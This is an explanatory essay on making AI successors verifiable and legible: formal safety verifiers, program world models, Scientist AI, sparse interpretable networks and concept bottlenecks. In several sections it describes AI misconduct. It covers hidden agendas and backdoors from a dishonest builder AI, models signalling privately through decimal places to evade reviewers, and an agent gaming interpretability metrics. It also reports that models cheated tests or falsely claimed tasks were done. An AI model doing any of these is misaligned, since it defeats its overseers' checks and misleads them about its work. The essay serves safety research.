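| Safety specification | Ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets | Hand-written formal rules for a comprehensive set of safety properties |
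| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proven upper limit on the chance of failure |

A system can model some things more accurately than others. A self-driving car might have a very accurate model of its own brakes and a rough one of pedestrians. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could make a model of human behaviour both readable and highly accurate, since such a model would amount to a human-level AI. They suggest that the model could instead list everything that people might do, without saying how likely each action is, and that the verifier could require the plan to be safe in every case. The water company could allow for customers drawing anywhere between 0 and 50 litres an hour. This keeps the model simple but makes the system cautious, and a car that had to be safe whatever pedestrians did would hardly ever be able to drive.

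Critics say that the world is too complicated for such a model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. They also argue that an AI able to carry out elaborate plans to harm people would need an accurate model of the world, so if such an AI is possible, an accurate enough world model must be possible too. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the dangerous AI's model could be stored in its weights in a form nobody could read. That model would also only have to be right about one way of causing harm, while the verifier's model has to cover every way. Their best reply is that any method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least means writing them down where people can dispute them.

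Dalrymple worked at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funding body, when the paper appeared. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme grew out of the same three-part plan.

### A tank with a missing valve

The water tank shows how a guarantee of this kind works and how it can fail. Suppose the tank holds 1,000 litres and has 300 in it. The AI proposes to pump in about 200 litres in each of three steps, which should bring the total to about 900 litres. The pump is slightly erratic, so the specification allows an overflow probability of up to 0.005 for the whole plan.

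Using the world model, the verifier shows that the chance of an overflow is at most 0.001 in each step. Call an overflow in the first, second and third steps A, B and C. Then

P(A or B or C) ≤ P(A) + P(B) + P(C) ≤ 0.001 + 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.003.

The first inequality is true because the sum counts every possible overflow at least once, and counts some twice if the tank can overflow in more than one step. It doesn't matter whether the steps are independent. The total is below 0.005, so the verifier approves the plan.

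Suppose the tank has a second inlet that the model leaves out, and this inlet's valve is stuck open, letting in 100 litres during each step. The tank contains about 600 litres after the first step and 900 after the second, and it overflows during the third, so the real chance of an overflow is close to 1. The proof is still correct, and a proof checker would accept it again, but it is about a tank with one inlet, so the figure of 0.003 isn't even a rough estimate for the real tank.

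Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a way to allow for errors in the model. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that is certain to be safe under the model will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.01, that is about 97% for three steps but 37% for a hundred. In the tank example, the probability of a model error over the three steps is at most 0.03. Adding the 0.003 from the pump brings the upper limit to 0.033, so the verifier would now reject the plan.

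But someone has to supply ε, the chance that the model has left something out, and an engineer who has never heard of the second inlet can only guess at it. Checking the model against the actual pipes is a separate job from checking the proof.

The company can also watch, while the system runs, for signs that the model is wrong, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend. The model predicts about 500 litres after the first step, but the gauge shows 600, so a monitor stops the pump. Stopping the pump isn't enough, because the open valve still lets in 100 litres per step and will fill the tank in four more. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore also want a trustworthy backup system that can bring the system to a safe state, which here might be a drain. Monitoring works if the error shows up before the damage. If the valve had stayed shut until the third step and then let in 400 litres at once, the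 gauge would have given no warning.

### World models that language models write

People can write the world model for a water tank by hand. For more complicated settings, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write the world model as a program. Researchers have been testing this idea in games and other small simulated worlds.

In WorldCoder, an early example from 2024, the agent tries some actions and records what happens. A language model then writes a Python function that predicts the next situation from the current one and an action, and another that returns the reward. If the program's predictions don't match the records, the language model revises it. The agent then plans by running the program to see where different actions would lead. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this is efficient, because the language model doesn't have to run once the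 program exists.

A single program can become long and tangled. PoE-World, which *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) cites as earlier work, uses a *product of experts*, which combines the predictions of many small programs. Each program gives a probability to every possible outcome. The system multiplies the programs' probabilities for each outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose one program gives an 80% chance that a ball will bounce up and 20% that it will bounce down, while another, which only models walls, gives 50% to each. The products are 0.4 and 0.1, which rescale to 80% and 20%, so the second program has no effect. If both programs had given 80% to the ball bouncing up, the combined probability would have been 94%. A person can read one small program at a time, and someone who discovers a second inlet could add a program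 for it without rewriting the others. But the final prediction depends on all the programs together.

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) provides the most useful recent evidence. It tests whether writing a world model as a program helps an AI agent play the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games that come without instructions. The agent has to find out what its actions do and what the aim is, and it scores more for finishing levels in fewer moves.

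Rodionov compared four versions of the agent. The first kept notes about the game in ordinary text. The second also had to maintain a working program that simulated the game. The third received regular prompts to simplify its program, and the fourth also had to check that its program reproduced every recorded observation exactly. All four could write and run code, so the comparison tested the effect of having to maintain a simulator. He ran each version with two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at two levels of reasoning effort.

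The version with all the requirements came first in all four settings, though sometimes narrowly, and it used substantially more resources. Having to maintain a program did not always help by itself, since with GPT-5.5 the agent that kept text notes did better than the one that only had to write a simulator. Using a stronger model or more effort often made a bigger difference than changing the version. Each combination played each game only once, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to luck.

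In a follow-up with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent that checked its program completed every public level in fewer than half the moves of the human baseline. But at the highest effort setting, the agent with text notes also completed every level, with 41% fewer moves than the baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games, and Rodionov did not test it on hidden games, so these scores are weak evidence of how it would do on unfamiliar ones.

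This is mildly encouraging for legible successors. The agents that had to keep a checked program used more computing time but did at least as well as those that didn't. But a strong enough model may not need the program, so developers who care only about results will have less reason to ask for one. The experiment also didn't measure whether people could understand the programs, which is what matters most to a verifier.

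Checking a program against past observations has the same weakness as the proof about the tank. Rodionov notes that a match shows only that the program is consistent with what the agent has seen. If the second valve was shut in every recording, a program that leaves out the valve will still reproduce them all.

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a system that turns the written rules of a game into a Python simulator, which avoids much of the guesswork because the rules are known. The survey explains that a program gives identical results every time and can be formally verified, unlike a language model that predicts what happens next. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent keeps track of a visual world in code, and a trained video model draws the pictures. A person could inspect the rules of that world but not the video model that turns them into images.

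Nearly all these worlds are small or artificial. A game has fixed rules, and an agent can replay it any number of times, but nobody can rerun events in a hospital to find out what a different drug policy would have done.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal and a pioneer of deep learning, wants to separate prediction from goals inside the AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a *Scientist AI* that explains what it observes and estimates probabilities but doesn't pursue goals.

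The system would have two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates theories, written as causes and effects that people can read, and gives more weight to those that are short and fit the data. The inference machine answers questions by taking a weighted average of all the theories' predictions. Computing this average exactly would take far too much computing power, so the inference machine is a neural network trained to approximate it.

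Only part of a Scientist AI would therefore be readable. Bengio and colleagues say the inference machine doesn't need to be as interpretable as the theories. They compare it to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but relies on quick intuition in everyday life. Users could ask for more and more detailed explanations of an answer, but the answer would still come from a neural network.

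Averaging over theories partly solves the problem of the missing valve. Suppose the records fit two theories equally well, one with a single inlet and one with a second inlet that would make the tank overflow. Ordinary training might settle on either, but a Scientist AI would keep both. In the weighting that Bengio and colleagues describe, each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its weight. If the second inlet takes five extra bits to describe, that theory has 1/32 of the weight of the simpler one, and the chance of an overflow is 1/33, or about 3%. This is about six times the limit of 0.005, so the plan would be blocked. Averaging helps only if the system generates the theory with the second inlet, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that training could miss a good theory altogether, as scientists do.

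Bengio and colleagues name three requirements for an agent: the ability to affect the world, goals, and intelligence. They argue that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI, and their proposed Scientist AI would restrict the first two. It could only output probabilities, and it would remember nothing from one question to the next. It would train on a fixed set of data, so it couldn't get a better score by changing the world to match its predictions.

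The AI's answers could still affect the world, because people would act on them. Suppose it predicts a shortage of bottled water, and people rush to the shops and cause one. A prediction of no shortage would also have come true, so the AI has some power over events through its choice of answer. Bengio and colleagues propose asking instead what would happen if nobody saw the answer, a question with only one correct reply. People would then have to work out for themselves how publishing the forecast might change the outcome.

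A theory could also contain a hidden agenda. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is unlikely because the agenda would make the theory longer. Ten extra bits would divide its weight by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and an elaborate plan would need many more than ten. This is a good argument about the theories, as long as the agenda doesn't also improve their predictions. It doesn't directly apply to the inference machine, a trained network that could learn something other than the average it is supposed to compute. Bengio and colleagues reply that the network will always be short of computing capacity, so any scheming would worsen its predictions and training would discourage it. That pressure would be weak if the agenda took almost no computation until some rare event triggered it. They acknowledge that this threat needs more research.

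If it worked, a Scientist AI could act as a guardrail, blocking another AI's actions when the estimated chance of harm was too high. It could also help people design more capable AI systems. Bengio and colleagues point out that an untrusted agent helping with design might propose code with back doors that people can't detect. They want to solve this problem of the dishonest builder by first making a builder that has no aims of its own.

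The approach is still at an early stage. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that researchers had tried the methods for weighing theories only on specialised subjects, with theories short enough for a fairly small network to write. Bengio now leads the research at LawZero, a non-profit organisation that aims to build a Scientist AI on the principle that understanding can be separated from preferences about how the world turns out. LawZero (2025) says it received a grant from the Gates Foundation for this work. In July 2026 it published a mathematical argument for the safety of such a predictor, which it announced in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (LawZero, 2026). Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA was donating computing resources, and it described these as essential for training and evaluating core components at scale, which suggests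 that a complete system is still some way off.

### Can harmless parts form a dangerous whole?

Critics of modular designs worry that every module could pass inspection while the whole system pursued something nobody had approved. Neural networks can have this problem with much smaller parts. Each weight is just a number, easy to understand and harmless by itself, but a few hundred billion weights can form a system that deceives people.

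A short piece of code can turn harmless parts into an agent. A model that predicts water levels has no goals, and neither does one that lists possible schedules. But a program that repeatedly requests a list, picks the schedule with the lowest predicted cost and carries it out turns them into a system that steers towards low costs. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could do this to a Scientist AI by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. A readable design helps because a reviewer can find the goal in the program that connects the parts.

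A goal that no single part contains is harder to notice. For example, the water company's maintenance model might recommend inspecting the sensors less often because they haven't failed for years. The budget model might then spend the savings on a bigger pump, and the scheduling model might run the pump closer to its limit because the sensors report no problems. Each recommendation is sensible, and a reviewer who read them one at a time might approve all three, but together they weaken the equipment that would warn people if something went wrong.

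One precaution is to train the models separately. If the company trained all three together to reduce total costs, training would reward any message between them that helped, including messages whose real meaning people couldn't see. The models could, for example, use the last decimal place of a forecast as a private signal. Separate training removes that reward, but it probably makes the system less effective because the models can't adapt to one another.

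The best reply to the worry that parts can cause harm in combination comes from guaranteed safe AI, where the verifier checks what the whole system proposes to do. The check applies whether the plan came from one model or fifty, and whether or not any of them had a harmful goal. If the specification requires a sensor inspection every month, the verifier will reject a maintenance schedule with fewer inspections, however reasonable each step towards it was. This protection depends on whether the specification and the world model cover the harm. The objection is more serious for constructability and open agency, which don't include such a check by default. They have to rely on tests of the complete system and on reviewers who look at how the parts interact.

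Even then, the verifier has to consider plans as a whole. If it approved any action with a 0.001 chance of causing an overflow, a controller that took 1,000 such actions would have a 63% chance of flooding the site, assuming the risks were independent. To prevent this, the verifier could keep a running total of the risk it has approved and refuse further actions once the total reached a set limit.

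## The case for neural networks designed to be read

Most of the modular designs above still contain trained networks that nobody can read, such as the petal detector in the flower recogniser and the inference machine in a Scientist AI. Some researchers want to make the networks themselves readable, so that a successor could keep the abilities that come from training without anyone having to translate them into code.

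A network consists of neurons, which each combine many incoming numbers into one output. The weights set how much each number counts. If every neuron stood for one idea, people could read a network by labelling its neurons, but many neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network with more ideas than neurons stores the ideas in overlapping combinations of neurons. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Anyone who watched only neuron 1 would see it respond to cats and chairs and might conclude that it made no sense. Using pairs lets a network store more ideas than it has neurons, because 1,000 neurons form 499,500 pairs.

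### Removing most of the connections

One way to discourage this overlap is to give each neuron very few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small transformers that learned to predict Python code. A weight of zero has the same effect as a missing connection, and in their sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Spreading an idea over many neurons takes many connections, so this limit favors keeping each idea in one place.

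Training works much as usual, except that after each adjustment of the weights, the program keeps only the largest weights in each block and sets the rest to zero. The number it keeps starts high and falls over roughly the first half of training. A weight that has gone to zero can return if later adjustments make it large enough, so the network can keep changing which connections it uses.

Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a piece of text with the same quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or text, because Python uses different code to add to each.

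For each task, the team looked for the smallest part of the network that could do the job alone, called a *circuit*. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average value, so that it could carry no information about the current example. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which roughly means giving the right answer a probability of 86%. Circuits in the sparse models were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary "dense" models that predicted code equally well. When the team instead disabled only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

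The circuit for quotation marks has just nine connections. An early layer computes two numbers for each piece of the code. One is high for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the network uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second number to the end of the text. If that number is positive, the network writes a double mark.

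Another circuit decides whether to close one square bracket or two. It averages a bracket signal over all the code so far and compares the average with a threshold, rather than counting open brackets. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A list inside a list has two open brackets, so after 10 pieces of code the average is 0.2, and the network correctly closes both. After 20 pieces, the average has fallen to 0.1, and the network closes only one. Gao and colleagues could not have learned how the circuit works from the network's correct answers alone. Understanding it let them predict that long lists would cause this mistake, and they were right. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

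This is the paper's best evidence that people had really understood something. It's easy to invent a plausible explanation of a circuit after seeing what it does, but much harder to predict an unfamiliar mistake using a wrong explanation.

### What the readable circuits cost

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. At that rate, a sparse equivalent of a model that cost $1 million to train would cost between $100 million and $1 billion. This is partly because AI chips are fastest at multiplying full blocks of numbers, while a sparse model's weights are few and scattered. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable AI models.

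Removing more weights makes a model easier to read but worse at predicting code. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights does better on both counts, because there are more places its connections can go. Gao and colleagues have so far struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while the largest language models have trillions of weights. They hope to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and to look for the patterns they find in those models in stronger ones.

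The team spent about a working day explaining each of three small circuits by hand, even though it had chosen them because they looked simple. The explanations cover only what the circuits do on the chosen tasks. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Some of its parts kept the same meaning on ordinary code and some did not. A verifier would also have to account for the other 32 connections to support a claim that a successor contains no harmful mechanism.

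*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a follow-up from July 2026, examined whether weights can be understood one at a time. This is hard in a dense network, where a single weight can contribute to many circuits and do something different in each. The paper covered OpenAI's sparse code model, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and, for comparison, another dense language model, Pythia-70m. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had an explanation of their own, far more than in the dense ones. This is encouraging because the result does not depend on choosing a task first. The paper also counts zeros as trivially interpretable, which is fair but can make the total look better than it is. If 999 weights in 1,000 are zero, 99.9% of the weights could count as interpretable even if nobody understood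 any of the nonzero ones.

### Reading a stand-in for the network

A sparse network's inefficiency matters less if the network doesn't have to replace a dense one. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse network alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the internal states of the two at each layer. They changed the number that represents the type of quotation mark in the sparse network and translated the change into the dense one. The dense network became much more likely to close a double quotation mark with a single one. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. The team suggests using this method for a narrow but important subject, such as deception, which would take much less computing than covering everything a frontier model does.

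But people who read a stand-in learn about the original only if the two compute in the same way. If the sparse network were itself the successor, people would run the same network they had read. That's a strong argument for readability by design, and recent work on the most common stand-ins makes it stronger.

These stand-ins are sparse autoencoders and transcoders. An autoencoder takes the network's internal state at one layer, rewrites it as a short list of active features, and reconstructs the state from the list. A transcoder produces a similar list but uses it to imitate one of the network's calculations. Another AI usually labels each feature based on the text that activates it. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* tested both kinds on small language models from five families by rewording sentences and checking whether the same features stayed active. In one example, a request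 about cultivating a pathogen activates features about disease. When the request is reworded slightly, the strongest features are about workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on them would let it through.

The researchers compared the 20 strongest features before and after each change. They measured overlap as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. In GPT-2's worst layer, replacing one word with a synonym cut the autoencoder's overlap to 0.27, or 8 or 9 shared features. When a language model rephrased the sentence, the overlap was 0.05, or about 2 shared features. GPT-2's transcoder was the most stable stand-in, keeping 16 or 17 of the 20 features after a synonym replacement and about 11 after a rephrasing.

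The stand-ins are only partly to blame. GPT-2 itself changed its prediction of the next word after 21% of the single-word replacements, and a faithful stand-in should change when the original does. To separate the two, the researchers used formal verification to measure how far a stand-in can drift from the original. For a region H of internal states around a given sentence, they look for a number δ such that

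|original(h) − stand-in(h)| ≤ δ for every state h in H,

where the inequality has to hold for each number in the output. H contains infinitely many states, so the verifier calculates limits for the whole region at once. An attack program also searches for the worst state it can find. If the attack finds a difference of 0.6 and the verifier proves that none exceeds 0.9, the true maximum lies somewhere between.

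The gap for GPT-2 was substantial in every layer and grew in the later ones, where it was arguably too large for the features to be interpreted meaningfully. Attacks also found larger differences in those layers, so the increase didn't come only from the verifier overestimating. The researchers then retrained one autoencoder to make it easier to verify, which reduced the certified limit by about 90% and the average number of active features by 81%, to 13.9. Only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features were provably safe from being displaced by a rewording. The researchers think GPT-2's own instability is a reasonable explanation for this.

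A certificate of this kind gives a guarantee for only one layer and only for inputs close to one sentence. It doesn't establish that the labels are right, and the stand-in may have no feature for something dangerous. To cover the whole model, each layer's certified region would have to contain everything the previous layer can output. If one layer can output anything between −5 and 5 and the next is certified only for inputs between −1 and 1, the guarantee doesn't extend through the second layer. For one GPT-2 layer, the certified region was about five times too small.

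Other researchers were already disappointed with these stand-ins. Astral Codex Ten describes how different teams made different feature maps of the same AI, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" but could respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text.

### Are ordinary networks already readable?

Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that people may not need a stand-in or a special design. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an AI start-up, and earlier helped establish the view that neurons mix unrelated ideas while at OpenAI.

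Cammarata's main example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. It responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers often used it to show that networks combine ideas arbitrarily. He now thinks it detects a V shape. According to Hindustan Times, the neuron also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, which fits a neuron for pointed things better than one for cats and cars.

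Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures as *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and comes to detect related things. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another seemed to respond to the letters "pr", to strings of random-looking characters and to some Bengali. When he decoded the strings, he found that they contained "pr" words.

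His figures for language models come from three different measurements.

| Model | Year | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | Neurons that Cammarata could interpret with the tools of the time | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | Neuron "poles" with one main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

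A pole is the positive or negative direction of a neuron's output. In Qwen3-32B, a newer language model, about another 7% of the poles had two related jobs, and Cammarata did not yet understand 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights and has promised a technical paper with more detail. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi calls the essay good work but warns against reading the numbers as a jump from 1.7% to 90% on the same scale. The models, the tools and the standard for success all changed. The sample size of 500 is a smaller concern, since chance alone would usually move a figure of 70% by no more than about four percentage points.

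The main weakness is the standard for success. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of his examples still mix ideas. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* also quotes his view that the essay is "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". A broad enough description can fit almost any collection of examples. A stricter test would have one person write the description and another use it to predict which new inputs will activate the neuron, including inputs that seem unrelated to its usual examples.

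Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised his essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron in the cat and car example does still detect both, with the V shape as their common feature. The essay has not been peer reviewed. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the opposite premise, that neurons with several distinct meanings are widespread in language models, and proposes a team of AI agents to explain these neurons.

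Other critics doubt that readable neurons would solve the main problem. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure could be right even if Cammarata's 90% is too, because a label describes what a neuron responds to, not what the network does with it. Anyone could label the neuron for quotation marks in OpenAI's sparse model, but it took a day's work to find out how the network closes a piece of text.

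Nanda's other objection matters most for a verifier. He worries that people may understand some of what a neuron does but find it hard to guarantee that their understanding is complete. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs, and a harmful combination could involve many more than two neurons. The 2–4% of neurons left unexplained are also a problem. In a network with a million neurons, that is 20,000 to 40,000, easily enough to contain a mechanism that a verifier would want to know about.

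Cammarata expects the work to get easier as it proceeds, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. He also thinks that larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. If so, the neurons of the most capable networks might be among the easiest to label, though there would be more of them. The idea that reading neurons directly might be most of what people need is, he says, highly speculative.

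One of his results supports designing networks to be readable, even though his thesis is that they don't need to be. When he first studied InceptionV1, he found almost no readable neurons in its last layer. After architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep networks learn, and with no change in the network's size or training data, he judged 99–100% of that layer's neurons to be easily readable. OpenAI's sparse models needed at least 100 times as much computing to become clearer, while this network became clearer without extra computing and also performed better. The result comes from one image network, and he judged the neurons himself. But if it holds for language models, an AI builder could look for designs that both perform better and are easier to read, and companies would have a reason to use them.

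### Giving the neurons their meanings in advance

Cammarata looks for meanings after training. A designer can also choose some of them beforehand by making the network pass its information through a layer of named concepts, a design called a *concept bottleneck*.

Suppose the bank from the earlier example trains a network to read each loan application and give three values between 0 and 1, for steady income, low debts and a recent default. A formula then produces the score, and the bank lends to anyone with 50 or more:

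score = 40 + 30 × (steady income) + 10 × (low debts) − 50 × (recent default).

An applicant with values of 1, 1 and 0 scores 80. If the network misreads an old default as a recent one, the score falls to 30, but a loan officer can see why and change the recent-default value from 1 to 0, which restores the score to 80. People can't correct an ordinary network this way because they don't know how to find a single number in it that represents "recent default".

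Language models need many more concepts than this. Guide Labs, a start-up with $9.3 million in early funding, has built one with about a billion weights that shows the human-understandable factors behind each output and the parts of the prompt and training data that mattered most. The company claims that these constraints don't reduce performance, as Rudin did for her mammogram network, but its announcement gives no benchmark scores to support this. The model is small by 2026 standards, but it suggests that the design can produce a working language model much larger than OpenAI's sparse networks.

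The explanation is complete only if all the information passes through the named concepts, but designers have a reason to let some bypass them. To predict the next word, a model has to track rhythm, spelling, tone and many other details, and no list of concepts will include them all. An extra path for the missing details would improve the predictions. If the bank's network had such a path, it could subtract 35 points from the applicant with a score of 80. The bank would then refuse a loan to someone whose listed concepts were all favourable, and the list would not show why.

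The bank could measure the effect by switching off the extra path and counting how many decisions change. If one decision in 1,000 changed, accuracy could differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. Even a change that small could matter, because the affected decisions might all concern the same group of applicants or be the ones a dishonest builder cared about. A verifier would have to look at which decisions changed as well as how many.

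Information can also get through inside the named values. If another network replaced the formula, the last decimal places could carry private signals, like those between the water company's models. Rounding every value to yes or no would prevent this. Three yes-or-no concepts have only eight combinations, so the bank could check the decision for each. A language model with 1,000 such concepts would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, which is far too many to check and leaves plenty of room for hidden signals.

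Rounding doesn't make the labels accurate, either. The network might mark every applicant from a prosperous district as having a "steady income", and if most of them did, ordinary tests would seldom reveal the problem. The part that turns an application into concepts is still a trained network, like the petal detector, so people need some other way to check what it bases those concepts on.

### Having an AI design the network

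People chose the sparsity rule and the bottleneck, but an AI that builds networks could search many more designs. It would need a measure of readability that a program could compute. The size of the smallest circuit is an obvious candidate because Gao and colleagues already calculate it automatically. However, they regard it as only a rough substitute for human understanding.

An agent that optimised circuit size could score well without making the network much easier to understand. If it had access to the 20 tasks, it could simplify only the circuits used for them and leave the rest of the network tangled. The verifier could prevent this by choosing the tasks after the design was finished. It would be harder to stop the agent from packing more information into each connection. The bracket circuit stores the depth of a list in the size of a single number, and a network could store many things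 at once in the same way. This would keep the circuit small but make each part harder to explain.

AI readers could also judge the result, since nobody could label millions of neurons by hand. Cammarata used modern AI tools to work on GPT-2 XL. But automatic scores can be high even when there is nothing to understand. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* cites a finding that autoencoders score about as well on networks with random weights as on trained ones. A random network has learned nothing, so a search guided by such a score could reward designs for labels that have little to do with what the network learned.

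The long lists of brackets suggest a better test. One reader, human or AI, would study the network's circuits and predict its answers on new examples, and another would predict the same answers without seeing the circuits. The examples should include some where the network makes mistakes, because anyone can predict a good network's answers fairly well by working out the right ones. A design would count as more readable if seeing the circuits helped the first reader predict those mistakes. This test would take much longer than counting connections, so a builder might use circuit size to narrow the search and use the prediction test only on the most promising designs.

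## The case that a successor is no more trustworthy than its builder

All these proposals could have an AI do design work that people can't do well enough themselves, and sceptics think this creates a dilemma. If people have good reason to trust the builder, they can use it directly, and a rebuild wastes money and probably some performance. If they don't, they would be relying on a successor designed by an AI that may have bad intentions and could design it to serve its own ends. Sceptics conclude that people have to settle whether they trust the builder before the successor is any use to them.

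*Godzilla Strategies* objects in a similar way to plans that rely mainly on one AI to save people from another. It concedes that with good enough interpretability tools, such a plan might have a decent chance of working, or would at least fail in ways people could detect in advance. But people with tools that good could probably learn a lot by reading the builder itself.

But the dilemma treats trust as yes-or-no. The people in charge will probably be unsure whether the builder is honest and will want to know how much a successful check on its design should reassure them.

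### How much a check can help

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its builder is dishonest. Assume that a dishonest builder always plants a flaw, an honest one always delivers a sound design, and the checks pass every sound design. The numbers are illustrative, and the last two assumptions favor the proposal.

Out of 1,000 companies in this position, 200 would have a dishonest builder. If checks catch 90% of flawed designs, 20 of those 200 designs pass, along with all 800 sound ones. A design that passes is therefore flawed with probability 0.02/0.82, or about 2.4%. If the checks catch only half of the flawed designs, the figure is 0.10/0.90, or about 11%. In general, if d is the chance that the builder is dishonest and c is the share of flawed designs that the checks catch,

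P(flawed, given that it passes) = d(1 − c) / [d(1 − c) + (1 − d)].

| Chance that the builder is dishonest | Checks catch 50% | Checks catch 90% | Checks catch 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 11% | 2.4% | 0.25% |
| 50% | 33% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

A company can gain a lot from a successor without first deciding whether to trust the builder. But it could also test the builder directly and use it if it passed. If those tests caught half of all dishonest builders, a builder that passed would still have an 11% chance of being dishonest, while the checked successor would have a 2.4% chance of being flawed. The case for rebuilding depends on this difference. If reading the successor revealed no more than testing the builder, the sceptics would be right that the successor is no more trustworthy.

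Supporters expect the successor to be easier to check because checking is often easier than making. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a website like Instagram. It takes a team of engineers years to write, but anyone can quickly check whether it works.

The same example shows where this reply fails. A visitor can see that the photos load, but not whether the site would send everyone's passwords to a stranger who logged in under a particular name. Once somebody finds that name, anyone can confirm the problem in seconds. Showing that no such name exists is much harder, and a formal proof could do so only if the specification ruled out the leak.

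*The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that even in ordinary programming, checking the work of coding agents has become harder than producing it. Any test or scoring rule only approximates what people want, and an AI trained to satisfy it will tend to exploit the difference. A company therefore shouldn't assume that its reviewers catch 90% of flaws unless it has measured how many planted flaws they find.

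If the checks also rejected half of the sound designs, the 2.4% would rise to 4.8%, because the same number of flawed designs would pass alongside half as many sound ones. Letting builders revise rejected designs and try again would raise it further. If every flawed version had an independent 10% chance of passing, a dishonest builder would get a flaw through within ten attempts about 65% of the time, and a design that passed would have a 14% chance of being flawed. The company could refuse all further designs from a builder after one failure, but that would also exclude honest builders who made mistakes, as they surely would.

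### Mistakes an honest builder doesn't know about

The first half of the dilemma assumes that people can safely use an honest builder as it is, but an honest AI may have flaws it hasn't detected. A network that judges loans might have learned to favour applicants from a prosperous district without being able to report this when asked. If it writes its rules down as code and the district appears in them, a loan officer can object. The network might instead leave the district out because it hasn't detected the preference, in which case the successor may not inherit it.

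This is a good reason to rebuild even a builder that people trust, but the builder can also unknowingly put mistakes into the new design. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a similar problem in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They ask what could go wrong if AIs did most of the research on making later AIs safe, even if none of the AIs doing it were *scheming*, or pursuing a hidden objective.

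They expect the AIs' mistakes to be harder to find than human ones. Training an AI on human approval discourages only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AIs also make mistakes that a reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an AI might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which a human researcher is unlikely to do because the name would reveal the test to the model being tested.

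An AI can be unreliable without having a secret plan. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. They say many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but expect this to change as AIs take on work that is harder to check.

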